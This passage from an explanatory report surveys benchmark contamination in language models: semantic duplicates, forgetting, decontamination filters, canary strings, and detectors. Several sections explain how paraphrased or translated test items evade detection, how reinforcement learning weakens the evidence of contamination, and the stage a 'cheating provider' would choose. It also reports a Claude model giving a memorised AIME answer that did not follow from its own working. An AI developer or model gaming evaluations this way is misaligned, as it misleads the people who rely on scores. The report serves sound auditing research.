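Spiesberger and colleagues studied semantic duplicates in a newer model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. They fine-tuned it on copies or rewritten versions of half the items in each benchmark, then tested it on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step solutions for the training examples. They trained the model for six epochs on MuSR and ten on each of the other two benchmarks.

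The MuSR items are long murder mysteries, each generated from a tree of facts and inferences. To make duplicates, the researchers generated new stories from the same trees, sometimes after changing branches that do not affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues and replaced categories, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the tasks and wrote new Python solutions.

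Each benchmark also had a control, a different benchmark from a related field: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. If a model improves on unseen items but not on the control, the researchers call the improvement shallow generalisation. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark and training text | Seen | Unseen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: no fine-tuning | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
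| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR: new stories, same trees | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR: new stories, most branches changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic: no fine-tuning | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic: reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic: shuffled, substituted and reworded | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP: no fine-tuning | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
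| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP: rewritten tasks and solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

(The scores without fine-tuning are for the whole benchmark, so small differences in difficulty between the halves could affect the gains.)

On MuSR, disguising the items did not reduce the gain. The model improved by about 20 points whatever the training text, and by as much on unseen mysteries as on seen ones. It had evidently learned how to solve this type of mystery rather than memorized the culprits. Opus's solutions contributed to the gain. In a shorter run on exact copies, the model reached 87.1 percent with solutions from Opus and 82.5 percent with solutions from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Training on a web page that quotes a mystery and names the culprit would probably help less than training on either model's solutions.

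ZebraLogic shows the opposite pattern. Exact copies added 11.5 points on seen items and 6.5 on unseen ones, but rewording alone made almost no difference. Combining all three changes lowered scores by 8.9 points on seen items and 8.5 on unseen ones. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the changes together moved the training examples too far from the real puzzles. The baseline is also contaminated, because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the test during reinforcement learning, the last stage of its original training. Its ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 percent in that stage. The researchers think this contamination probably caused the rise, although the other training data may have contributed.

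On MBPP, exact copies raised scores mainly on seen items, while rewritten tasks raised them about equally on the seen and unseen halves. Each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gains of 7 to 9 points from rewritten tasks are much less certain than those on MuSR. Rewritten tasks also raised the score on the control, HumanEval, by nearly 12 points, more than on MBPP. The model seems to have become better at programming, rather than generalising only shallowly. The rewritten solutions used varied approaches and explained every line in a comment, which may have made them good training data.

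The lack of improvement on the other two benchmarks, used as controls, is weak evidence. Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on TrueDetective, where guessing scores about 24, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. ARC-Challenge asks about science and has little to do with logic grids. The researchers acknowledge both problems. They also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Full fine-tuning might produce larger or smaller gains.

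In another comparison, the model trained on non-duplicate texts whose embeddings were close to those of test items. This changed MuSR and MBPP scores by less than 3 points and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9 percent. Similarity of topic is therefore not enough to produce the gains. But if those texts kept their own answers instead of getting solutions from Opus, part of the difference may be due to Opus's solutions.

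### A test at an estimated natural rate

Those experiments still used far more duplicates than a developer would normally collect by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore estimated a natural rate of duplication from MBPP. They took the 0.1 percent of training texts most similar to each problem and judged 40 percent of them to be duplicates. Multiplying the two gives 0.04 percent, or four duplicates of each problem per 10,000 training texts.

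They applied this rate to MuSR, which has no natural duplicates in Olmo 3's post-training data. The clean training set had 10,000 ordinary examples. In the contaminated set, rewritten mysteries replaced 500 of these, four for each of 125 seen items. A third set had four exact copies of each seen item instead. The table shows accuracy after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Items | Clean | Rewritten duplicates | Exact copies |
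|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Rewritten duplicates raised accuracy on unseen items by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5, all statistically significant. They raised it at least about as much as exact copies did, though none of the differences between the two was significant at this stage.

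The Olmo 3 result is the weakest. After five passes, the clean model scored 57.4 percent on unseen items and the contaminated one 56.5, so contamination had produced no gain. Over the next five passes, the clean model fell to 51.0 percent, which is barely above chance because each mystery has two suspects. That drop accounts for more than half of the final gap. The contaminated model finished only 5 points above the clean model's earlier score. The clean Qwen models kept improving, so their results do not have this problem.

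It is also debatable whether the rate is natural. Each item had only four duplicates per 10,000 examples, but duplicates of 125 items together made up 5 percent of the data. After ten passes, the model had trained on some version of each seen mystery 40 times. Most of the natural MBPP duplicates were also loose, such as different problems with the same algorithm, while the rewritten mysteries kept the answer and the reasoning needed to reach it. The experiment therefore used close duplicates at a rate taken mostly from loose ones.

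The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' count of duplicates in all the data they searched. They found tens to a hundred per MBPP problem in about 350 million texts, or at most three in ten million. This lower rate may count only the candidates that the judge examined, whereas the estimate extrapolates from a sample, but the two differ by more than a thousandfold, so the true rate is very uncertain.

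### Why the gains differ so much

Differences in starting scores explain little of the variation in gains. A model that starts at 29 percent can gain more points than one that starts at 55, so gains are easier to compare as a share of the distance to 100 percent. Trained on reworded items, Llama 2 13B covered 69 percent of that distance on MMLU and 93 percent on GSM8K. Phi-2, trained on five copies, covered 20 percent on MMLU and 28 percent on GSM8K.

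Differences in exposure to the test items probably explain most of this gap. Yang and colleagues repeated the MMLU items 16 times with no other text mixed in, while Dekoninck and colleagues used at most five copies, mixed with nine times as much other text. Repetition mainly strengthens the memory of particular items. For Phi-2, using five verbatim copies instead of one raised the gain on seen items from 22 to 43 points, but raised the gain on unseen items only from 8 to 11.

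Larger models also seem to gain more from training on reworded test questions. After the same training, the larger CodeLlama closed 70 percent of the gap to a perfect HumanEval score, compared with 52 percent for the smaller one.

Yang and colleagues compared the contaminated model with the original, so the gains they reported include any improvement from fine-tuning itself. In the Phi-2 experiment and the natural-rate test, the baseline was a model fine-tuned on clean data, which removes part of that effect.

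### Forgetting

In all of the fine-tuning experiments, the models were tested soon after contamination. A question that leaks into pretraining may be followed by trillions of words of other text. To study the effect of such leaks, Bordt and colleagues trained small models from scratch, inserting exact copies of questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random points in the training data. They then compared accuracy on these questions with accuracy on 10,000 held-out questions.

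When models were trained on the amount of data recommended by the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 guideline of about 20 training tokens per parameter, even a few copies of a test question had a large effect on scores. A model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 52.1 percent on questions held out of its training data, 67.6 percent on those that appeared four times and 95.4 percent on those that appeared 144 times.

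Training on more data weakened the effect. For a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies of each test question raised the score by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of data, but had no measurable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. In another run, the researchers inserted all the copies early. After training on five more Chinchilla amounts of clean text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen. Part of the effect remained when the clean text was the same 100 million tokens repeated, rather than new text.

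They then inserted four copies of four benchmarks into the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. Scores rose by an average of 17 points. After 13 percent of the remaining training, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points on two of the benchmarks and no significant gain on the others.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the decay setting, each step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − γλ. What the model learned at step t₁ therefore shrinks by step t₂ to the fraction

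w = (1 − γλ)^(t₂ − t₁)

if the learning rate stays constant. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5 percent is left after 100,000 steps. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, models forgot faster than this. On that basis, the researchers estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40 percent of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10 percent.

Some leaks remain harmful even though models forget. Models remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training, which is how a widely quoted question would appear in web data. Larger models also forget more slowly. OLMo-7B needed 5.9 times as many tokens as OLMo-1B to forget the same amount, close to the ratio of their sizes. Contamination during fine-tuning comes near the end of training, so little new text follows it. Dekoninck and colleagues give this as one reason a cheating provider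 would choose that stage.

Bordt and colleagues also left out reworded items, because they expected their small models to be worse than larger ones at connecting related texts and so to understate the effect. It is therefore still unclear how quickly a model forgets a paraphrase. They found no benefit on unseen items. A model that scored over 97 percent on the contaminated questions scored 42.2 percent on the held-back ones, compared with 41.9 percent for a clean model. They had removed near-duplicates within and across the benchmarks, so one question could not give away the answer to another. The test also only compared the probabilities of the answer options, so a model had less to gain from practice at working out and writing answers than it would on GSM8K or MuSR.

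### Training with and without a filter

The most direct way to test whether a filter matters is to train one model on filtered data and another on the same data unfiltered. Idahl and colleagues did this with 0.6-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens of English web text. Their n-gram filter removed 34,969 of about 155 million documents, or 0.02 percent. On five common benchmarks, including HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, the two models scored similarly throughout training, and neither was consistently better.

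The result fits what is known about forgetting, because 100 billion tokens is about eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for a model of this size. But the comparison could not have detected much. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had the most matches but was not among the five benchmarks tested. Both training sets also contained the paraphrases and translations that the filter missed, so the experiment measures only the effect of the text the filter removed.

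## What passes the filters in real training data

Test questions get past filters even when nobody is trying to evade them. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 documents one case.

### AIME questions in Claude Opus 4.5's training data

Anthropic applied the three filters described earlier, which look for exact question-answer pairs, overlap in 20-grams, and canary strings. Its staff then ran text searches on the remaining data, using questions, answers and descriptions from the benchmarks on which the company reports scores. They found little contamination for many of these benchmarks, but AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, was an exception. Staff had noticed that some of the model's answers to AIME questions were correct but did not follow from its working.

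One of these questions asks for the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 is nonempty and has 2025 as its least common multiple. The required answer is m + n, where m/n is the probability in lowest terms. The model correctly found that 2025 has 15 divisors, that these form 32,768 subsets, and that 27,904 of the subsets have the required least common multiple. It then subtracted one for the empty set, which its count had already excluded. The resulting fraction, 27,903/32,768, is in lowest terms, so the sum should have been 60,671. The model instead wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 = 237, which is the correct answer to the original question.

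The correct answer is 237. Without the mistaken subtraction, the fraction is 27,904/32,768, which reduces to 109/128, and 109 + 128 = 237. The model never wrote that reduction. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is unlikely. Anthropic thought the answer suggested memorisation, and its investigation found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-generated answers in the training data.

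Anthropic attributes these misses to formatting differences, but the kinds of text it found suggest other causes too. A solution doesn't have to repeat the question, so a filter that compares training text with the question may have nothing to match. A language model's answer has its own wording throughout. The competition's organisers write for students rather than AI developers, so the original questions presumably carry no canary string.

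Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) refers readers to the same procedure. Anthropic reports in the card that the model scored 99.79 percent on the 2025 AIME and warns that contamination may have inflated the score.

By April 2026, Anthropic had a similar problem with BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company explains that some answers had leaked online, could not easily be identified, and had probably reached the pretraining data. The model scored 86.9 percent with search tools and 24.0 percent with neither tools nor a separate reasoning stage. Some responses in the second setting contained long stretches of genuine deduction, so Anthropic also looked at the short responses alone. It considers their accuracy, 15.1 percent, a better upper bound on memorisation.

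The card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) has no section on decontamination. The only data-cleaning methods Anthropic mentions are deduplication and classification. Some of the tests in the card are newer than the training data, so Anthropic did not need to filter for them. For example, the model's knowledge ends in May 2026, and it scored full marks on the International Mathematical Olympiad held that July.

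### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Only Anthropic can search Claude's training data, but Olmo 3's is public, and Spiesberger and colleagues searched five of the datasets used to train it. They searched a random 1 percent of the main pretraining data and of a smaller, higher-quality mix, keeping each source's share the same. They also searched all the data from three later stages of training: 2 million prompts with responses, 260,000 pairs of better and worse responses, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. In total, they compared each test item with about 350 million texts.

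Every MBPP problem and 75.9 percent of the 468 Codeforces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. Each of the five datasets contained duplicates for both benchmarks. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a duplicate, presumably because more people write exercises like them.

Many of these duplicates are ordinary programming exercises. The search matched one MBPP task, reversing only the vowels in a string, to a Java program that does the same thing and has a comment dating it to 2018. MBPP came out in 2021, so the program cannot be a leak from the benchmark. MBPP's problems were meant for entry-level programmers, and programmers had been posting solutions to such problems for years. Another task, picking out the even numbers in a list, matched a training exercise with the same goal.

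A duplicate's solution need not be correct. The duplicate of MBPP's sphere-volume task is a C function that multiplies by 4/3. In C, dividing the integer 4 by the integer 3 gives 1, so the function returns three-quarters of the true volume. It still counts as a duplicate because the judge was instructed to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions. A model could still benefit from training on it, because the same formula gives the right answer in Python, the language MBPP uses.

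Most of the duplicates were less close than these. As the table in the first section shows, the most common form for both benchmarks was a different problem with the same algorithm. The model that sorted the pairs was told that they were duplicates and only had to choose a form, so its labels do not independently confirm that they were.

The search found no duplicates of the MuSR murder mysteries. The most similar training texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and the researchers read them and found none that resembled a MuSR problem. MuSR's stories come from a program and a language model, so people are unlikely to write similar ones by chance. But the search could easily have missed a few copies in the pretraining data. A page that occurs once in that data had a 1 in 100 chance of being sampled, and a page with 50 copies had only about a 40 percent chance of appearing at least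 once.

### Verbatim copies of ZebraLogic

The search also found verbatim copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic's 1,000 logic puzzles in the reinforcement-learning data. Any n-gram filter should catch such copies. The figure is a minimum because the researchers checked only the ten most similar training texts for each puzzle. The share was 70 percent or more for puzzles with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger, which are generally harder and leave a model more room to improve.

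The copies probably passed because nobody had checked this dataset against this benchmark, or because the check had a fault. A weakness in text matching is an unlikely cause, since the wording had not changed. A developer can miss verbatim copies by leaving a benchmark off the list to be checked, or by adding a dataset after the filter has run. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

### Rerunning published filters on the duplicates

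Spiesberger and colleagues then tested whether the filters described in other developers' reports would have removed the MBPP and Codeforces duplicates. They reproduced each pipeline from its published description and added some standard methods for comparison. One of these, code-clone detection, looks for copied programs, including those with renamed variables. The table shows the percentage of confirmed duplicate pairs that each method removed.

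| Method | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character rule | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram rule | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone detection | Not run | 0.21% |
| UniXcoder embeddings | Not run | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages are not overall detection rates, because the researchers specifically selected pairs that were semantic duplicates, which word matching handles worst. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, so the percentages also exclude the plain copies it removed. A filter that had deleted 99 percent of all contaminated documents could still score close to 0 on the rest.

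The loose definition of a duplicate also lowers the rates. In 63.2 percent of the Codeforces pairs, the two problems are different and share only an algorithm. Text matching is not meant to catch such pairs, and many developers would not want to remove them. But the filters also missed most of the closer pairs. The percentages correspond to 1,150 Codeforces pairs, of which 423 are closer matches, and the methods together removed 125 of the 1,150. Even if all 125 were among the closer matches, the methods together caught at most 30 percent of those matches, and GPT-4's rule, the best single method, caught at most 18 percent.

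The model that sorted the Codeforces pairs labelled 176 of them (15.3 percent) as nearly word-for-word restatements. Together, the methods removed only 125 pairs of any kind, so at least 51 of these restatements passed every filter.

Rates for MBPP are lower still, partly because its task descriptions are short. For example, "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere." has ten words and 48 characters, so on its own it is too short to trigger the 13-gram rule or the 50-character rule.

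Two of the rows need caution. Anthropic's 40 percent threshold is ambiguous, so a reconstruction may be stricter or looser than the real filter. Olmo 3's own pipeline removed 5.83 percent of the Codeforces pairs from data that the team had supposedly already filtered with it. The team may not have checked every dataset against Codeforces, or may have used different settings.

On Codeforces, the filters together removed considerably more pairs than any single one did. GPT-4's rule removed 75 pairs, and the others removed 50 that it missed. Running several lightweight filters therefore helps a little, but nearly nine in ten of these duplicates still passed.

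### Earlier searches of open datasets

Accidental duplicates were already present in 2023, when Yang and colleagues ran their LLM decontaminator on public datasets that developers were using. The table shows how many test items had a rephrased copy in some of these datasets.

| Training data | Benchmark | Items with a copy | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 31 | 18.9% |
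| StarCoder-Data (2.4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 26 | 15.9% |
| CodeExercise-Python | HumanEval | 26 | 15.9% |
| CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 21 | 12.8% |
| RedPajama (16 GB sample) | HumanEval | 14 | 8.5% |
| MathInstruct | MATH | 769 | 15.4% |
| MATH training set | MATH | 79 | 1.6% |
| FLAN (reasoning examples) | MMLU | 76 | 0.5% |

The Stack is a collection of source code from public repositories. The researchers searched only a small sample of it, so the full dataset probably contains copies of more problems. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each one accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the score.

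A copy of a benchmark question can look quite different from the original. One MMLU question asks what type of meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich and gives four options. FLAN, a collection of training tasks, contains a reading exercise that describes the sandwich, including the corned beef, and then asks what the meat is. The exercise omits MMLU's options, and most of its text is the passage.

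Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates for a much larger share of test items in 2026. They suggest that this is because they searched deeper and in a larger corpus, though the benchmarks and definitions also differed. Depth can explain only part of the gap. Yang and colleagues checked one candidate per test item in CodeAlpaca and found copies of 12.8 percent of HumanEval, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues needed only one candidate to find a duplicate for about 90 percent of MBPP problems. The rest must come from the larger corpus, the simplicity of MBPP's tasks and the broader definition, which also counts a more general problem as a duplicate.

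### How synthetic data creates paraphrases

CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 model-generated exercises, had copies of more HumanEval problems than the RedPajama sample of 1.6 million texts. The rate was about one problem for every 950 texts in CodeAlpaca, compared with one for every 116,000 in RedPajama. Some of this difference is expected, because CodeAlpaca consists entirely of short exercises like HumanEval's, while RedPajama's code comes from all kinds of software.

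A model can produce a test question without being asked for one in at least two ways. It may paraphrase a question it saw in training. It may also, without having seen the question, generate the most typical exercises on a topic, which benchmark authors also tend to choose. Either way, the wording is new. Yang and colleagues cite an example from Phi-1's developers, who built a small coding model. Much of their synthetic data resembled HumanEval problems, but n-gram matching did not detect the overlap.

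Developers also have language models rewrite existing web pages to get more training text. If a page quotes a test question, the rewritten page may contain a paraphrase of it. As with translation, the developer can avoid this by filtering the original pages first. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that Olmo 3's pretraining data contains relatively little rewritten text. They therefore expect semantic duplicates to be more common in the private data of companies that use such methods heavily.

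Contamination also spreads from one dataset to another. CodeAlpaca was used to train several well-known models, including Tulu. MathInstruct draws on the MATH training set, among other sources, and contained copies of almost ten times as many MATH test problems as that training set did. A developer who combines such datasets also gets any contamination that their creators' filters missed.

### Canary strings

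A developer can search for a canary string instead of the text of a question. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks from 2022, includes a unique string of hexadecimal characters in its files. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, other benchmarks then adopted the idea, and many included the BIG-bench string in their own so that a search for the original would also find theirs. Some authors also add a canary string to blog posts about evaluations.

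Searching for a fixed string takes little compute and works however the rest of the document is worded. It can also find benchmarks that the developer has never heard of, whereas text matching needs a list of test items. But the string marks a file, not the questions in it, so a question usually loses the string when somebody quotes, paraphrases or translates the question or extracts it into a new dataset.

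Several models can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string, so their training data must have contained it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, reported that Gemini 3 reproduced the string reliably and concluded that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

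The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because the string also appears in articles and discussions that contain no test items, and a model could have learned it from those. If a model reproduces the string, we can infer that the developer did not remove every document containing it, but we cannot tell what else those documents contained.

The result for Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain, because Anthropic states that it removed documents containing the BIG-bench string. The post calls this mysterious and suggests no cause. One possible cause is that some copies of the string had a line break or a missing hyphen, which an exact search would miss.

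The explanation for Gemini is simpler. Dave Orr, who works on AI at Google, confirmed that the company searches for the contents of benchmarks instead of filtering on canary strings. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that this method is weaker because it would miss benchmarks that Google had not thought to exclude, records of models working through test problems, and conversations about the answers, such as a group of ornithologists debating a benchmark question about hummingbirds.

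Orr also appears to have written a reply to the post, arguing that Google's filter is the stronger of the two because it removes text containing a benchmark question whether or not a canary string is present, so it should catch both the hummingbird question and the models' working. The reply acknowledges that the filter is surely imperfect and makes no claims about other companies' models.

The reply is right about the most common kind of leak, a benchmark question quoted without a canary string. But it depends on the filter recognising the question, and the text-matching pipelines that Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt each removed less than 7 percent of the semantic duplicates. Google's filter was not among them. The ornithologists might also discuss the answer without quoting the question, and then only a canary string would identify the page, if someone had added one.

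There is a good case for using both methods, because they fail on different texts and searching for a fixed string takes very little compute. The reply supports using both, as does *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a review of the model. Anthropic also asks people to attach canary strings to the answers that models give on public benchmarks. Canary strings would have helped with the model-generated AIME answers in Anthropic's own training data, but only if the people who posted those answers had included them.

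## Testing the finished model instead of the data

A researcher or customer who doubts a score but lacks the training data can usually only query the model, and what they can learn depends on what it returns. Some services return only an answer, while others also return the probability the model assigned to each token. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute these probabilities and inspect the network's internal activity. Dekoninck and colleagues call these three levels black-box, grey-box and white-box access.

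Some tests try to identify individual seen items. Others ask only whether the developer trained on any part of the benchmark.

### The signals

A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Its loss on a text x of T tokens is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

L(x) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Training lowers a model's loss on the training text, so an unusually low loss on a test item suggests that the item was in the training data. (Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power of the loss.) But predictable sentences have a low loss even when they weren't in the training data.

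Min-K% is meant to avoid this problem by averaging over only the least likely tokens, such as the bottom 5 percent. For example, the words "Janet's ducks lay" don't make 16 a better guess than 12 or 20, so a model that assigns 16 a high probability was probably trained on the question.

Another approach is to subtract the loss of a second, reference model, because a sentence that is merely easy will be easy for both. But the auditor needs a comparable model that has not trained on the test, and Dekoninck and colleagues point out that there often isn't one.

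Comparing a model's scores on original and reworded questions requires only knowing which answers were right, so it works on any model. A model that scores higher on the published wording may have memorised it, or the new wording may just be harder. *CleanScore* cites a case in which uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of the HellaSwag benchmark than on the originals. Its own audit estimates how much rewording alone changes scores by having each model answer original and reworded versions of unpublished questions.

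### How to score a detector

Researchers usually test a detector on a model when they know which items were in its training data and which were not. One measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random item from the training data than to a random item outside it. Random guessing scores 50 percent, and a perfect detector scores 100 percent.

The other common measure is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The researcher sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags, say, 1 percent of unseen items, and measures the share of seen items it flags. Random guessing would also flag 1 percent of seen items. This measure is more relevant to an accusation of cheating, because AUROC also depends on how well the detector ranks items that nobody would flag.

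### Paraphrase

Dekoninck and colleagues tried five detectors on the Phi-2 models described earlier. The table shows the percentage of seen items that each detector flagged at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Signal | Verbatim, one copy | Verbatim, five copies | Reworded, one copy | Reworded, five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 6.72 | 21.16 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
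| Min-K% | 6.47 | 20.31 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Loss compared with the same text in lower case | 3.61 | 14.34 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Loss compared with a reference model | 2.33 | 4.72 | 1.07 | 1.59 |
| Overlap between the model's output and the benchmark's answer | 1.48 | 5.59 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With five copies, the best detector catches 21 percent of the verbatim items but only 1.18 percent of the reworded ones. No detector exceeds 1.6 percent on reworded items, which is barely better than guessing, even though training on those items raised the model's score.

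These detectors fail because they measure how well the model predicts the benchmark's exact words. Training on the reworded question about Janet, in which her ducks "produce" eggs, does not make the model more likely to predict the original word, "lay". The model can still apply the method and answer it learned to the original question, but these detectors hardly measure that. Fine-tuning in these experiments also trained the model to predict only the answers, so it was unlikely to memorise the questions.

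Even the 21 percent detection rate is not much use for finding individual leaked items. If 20 questions out of 1,000 had leaked, a detector with that rate would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag about ten.

Another method that Dekoninck and colleagues tested gives one score to a whole benchmark. It makes small changes to each question and counts how often the model predicts the changed version less well than the original. Its author treated scores above 0.85 as a sign of contamination. On GSM8K, the clean model scored 0.55, the model trained on five verbatim copies scored 0.99, and the one trained on five reworded copies scored 0.37, so the model trained on reworded copies looked less contaminated than the clean model. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, no model scored above 0.14, however it had been trained.

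Comparing scores on the original and reworded questions worked no better. The model trained on five reworded copies gained 15 points on both the original questions and a fresh rewording, so the comparison showed no gap.

Comparing a model's accuracy on the original questions and on paraphrases can also miss most of the effect of a verbatim leak. *CleanScore* fine-tuned four models on the exact wording of 100 GSM8K questions, repeating the training with four random seeds. Accuracy rose by 25 points on these questions, relative to questions that had not been leaked, and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. An auditor who compares the two wordings sees only the difference of about six points. The paper estimates that such an audit misses 76 percent of the effect, with an interval from 50 to 113 percent, so it may miss all of it. The comparison works best on models that have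 memorised only the wording, like the ones trained from scratch on copies of MATH.

### Translation

Translation removes even the words that a paraphrase would keep. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* describes four models fine-tuned on Arabic translations of MMLU questions. Their scores on the English test rose, but Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, had an AUROC of only 33 to 44 percent on the English questions. An AUROC below 50 percent for every model may mean that the seen and unseen questions also differed in some other way, so it is unclear exactly why the detector failed. According to the same paper, Yao and colleagues' translated test sets also got past conventional detectors.

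A second test shuffled the answer options, hid one of the wrong ones and asked the model to fill it in. If the model gives the option's original position, it has probably memorised the question's layout. Llama 3.2 1B did this 64.5 percent of the time after training on half of the translated questions, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. Qwen3 stayed near or below 25 percent at every level of exposure, and Mistral stayed near zero.

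The researchers then measured how often a model gave the same answer in English, Arabic and French. After training on half of the translations, this share rose from 18 to 53 percent for Llama and from 9 to 80 percent for Qwen. It changed only modestly for Mistral, whose English score had risen the most. A model that can answer the questions in all three languages without having trained on them should also be consistent. The rise is informative only because the researchers could compare each model with a clean version, which an outside auditor would not have.

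### Further training

Developers usually fine-tune a reasoning model on worked solutions, then train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems correctly. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports that reinforcement learning makes contamination from the fine-tuning stage harder to detect. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors, in percent, for a Qwen2.5-7B model that had trained on half the questions in six reasoning benchmarks.

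| Signal | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Loss compared with a reference model | 89.1 | 80.1 |
| Loss | 75.5 | 61.3 |
| Min-K% | 75.0 | 61.3 |

Longer reinforcement learning further weakened the signals of contamination, but ordinary fine-tuning on additional clean data did not weaken them. The model had not forgotten the test questions, since it kept most of its score advantage. The researchers attribute the weakening to a component that many reinforcement-learning methods share, so a developer who had accidentally trained on test questions could erase much of the evidence without meaning to.

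They also contaminated four models that could already reason well, as the last step of training. From the start, the detectors did little better than guessing on these models. The detector that used a reference model had an average AUROC between 52 and 66 percent, depending on which model was tested. Training had raised the probabilities that the models gave to their own solutions about as much on unseen questions as on seen ones, probably because the models had learned how to solve that kind of question. The detectors rely on a difference between seen and unseen questions, so they cannot detect a gain shared by both.

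Reasoning models are even harder to audit because they train on long worked solutions that developers keep private, while benchmarks usually contain only questions and final answers. The researchers therefore had to run the detectors on solutions the model generated, which may differ from the ones it trained on.

### Invalid comparisons

The signal from a single item is weak, but an auditor can combine signals from many items. Dataset inference computes several loss-based signals for each item in a suspect set and in a set the model has not seen. A statistical test then checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

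The result is meaningful only if the sets would look alike to a model trained on neither. Braun (2026) writes in *Excess Separability* that, without contamination, someone who had only an item's text should do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. Many published evaluations break this rule by taking the seen items from before a model's training cutoff and the unseen ones from after it. Braun cites earlier work in which a classifier that never queried the model could tell such sets apart because newer texts cover newer topics. When other researchers used a fairer split, tests of individual texts did barely better than chance for Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

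Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, 2026) tested three methods on 25 models, most with known training data. Only 201 of the 335 results were correct, counting inconclusive ones as failures. Under controlled conditions, dataset inference gave 28 correct results out of 32 on parts of the Pile, the public corpus used to train Pythia. But on OLMo 2, it wrongly reported that all three model sizes had trained on the practice questions of MMLU and of DROP. The researchers had used each benchmark's test questions as the unseen set, and they suggest the practice questions differ from these in difficulty, style or construction.

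When a comparison is invalid, a larger sample only provides stronger statistical evidence of a difference that has nothing to do with training.

CoDeC, another of the three methods, shows how much the choice of unseen data matters. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) measure a model's confidence in an item, then measure it again after placing another item from the same dataset before it. The added item usually raises confidence if the dataset is new to the model, but may lower it if the model has memorised the data. The score is the share of items for which confidence falls. In their experiments, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9 percent, compared with 78.5 for Min-K% and 75.7 for loss. All the unseen datasets were newer than the models' training data.

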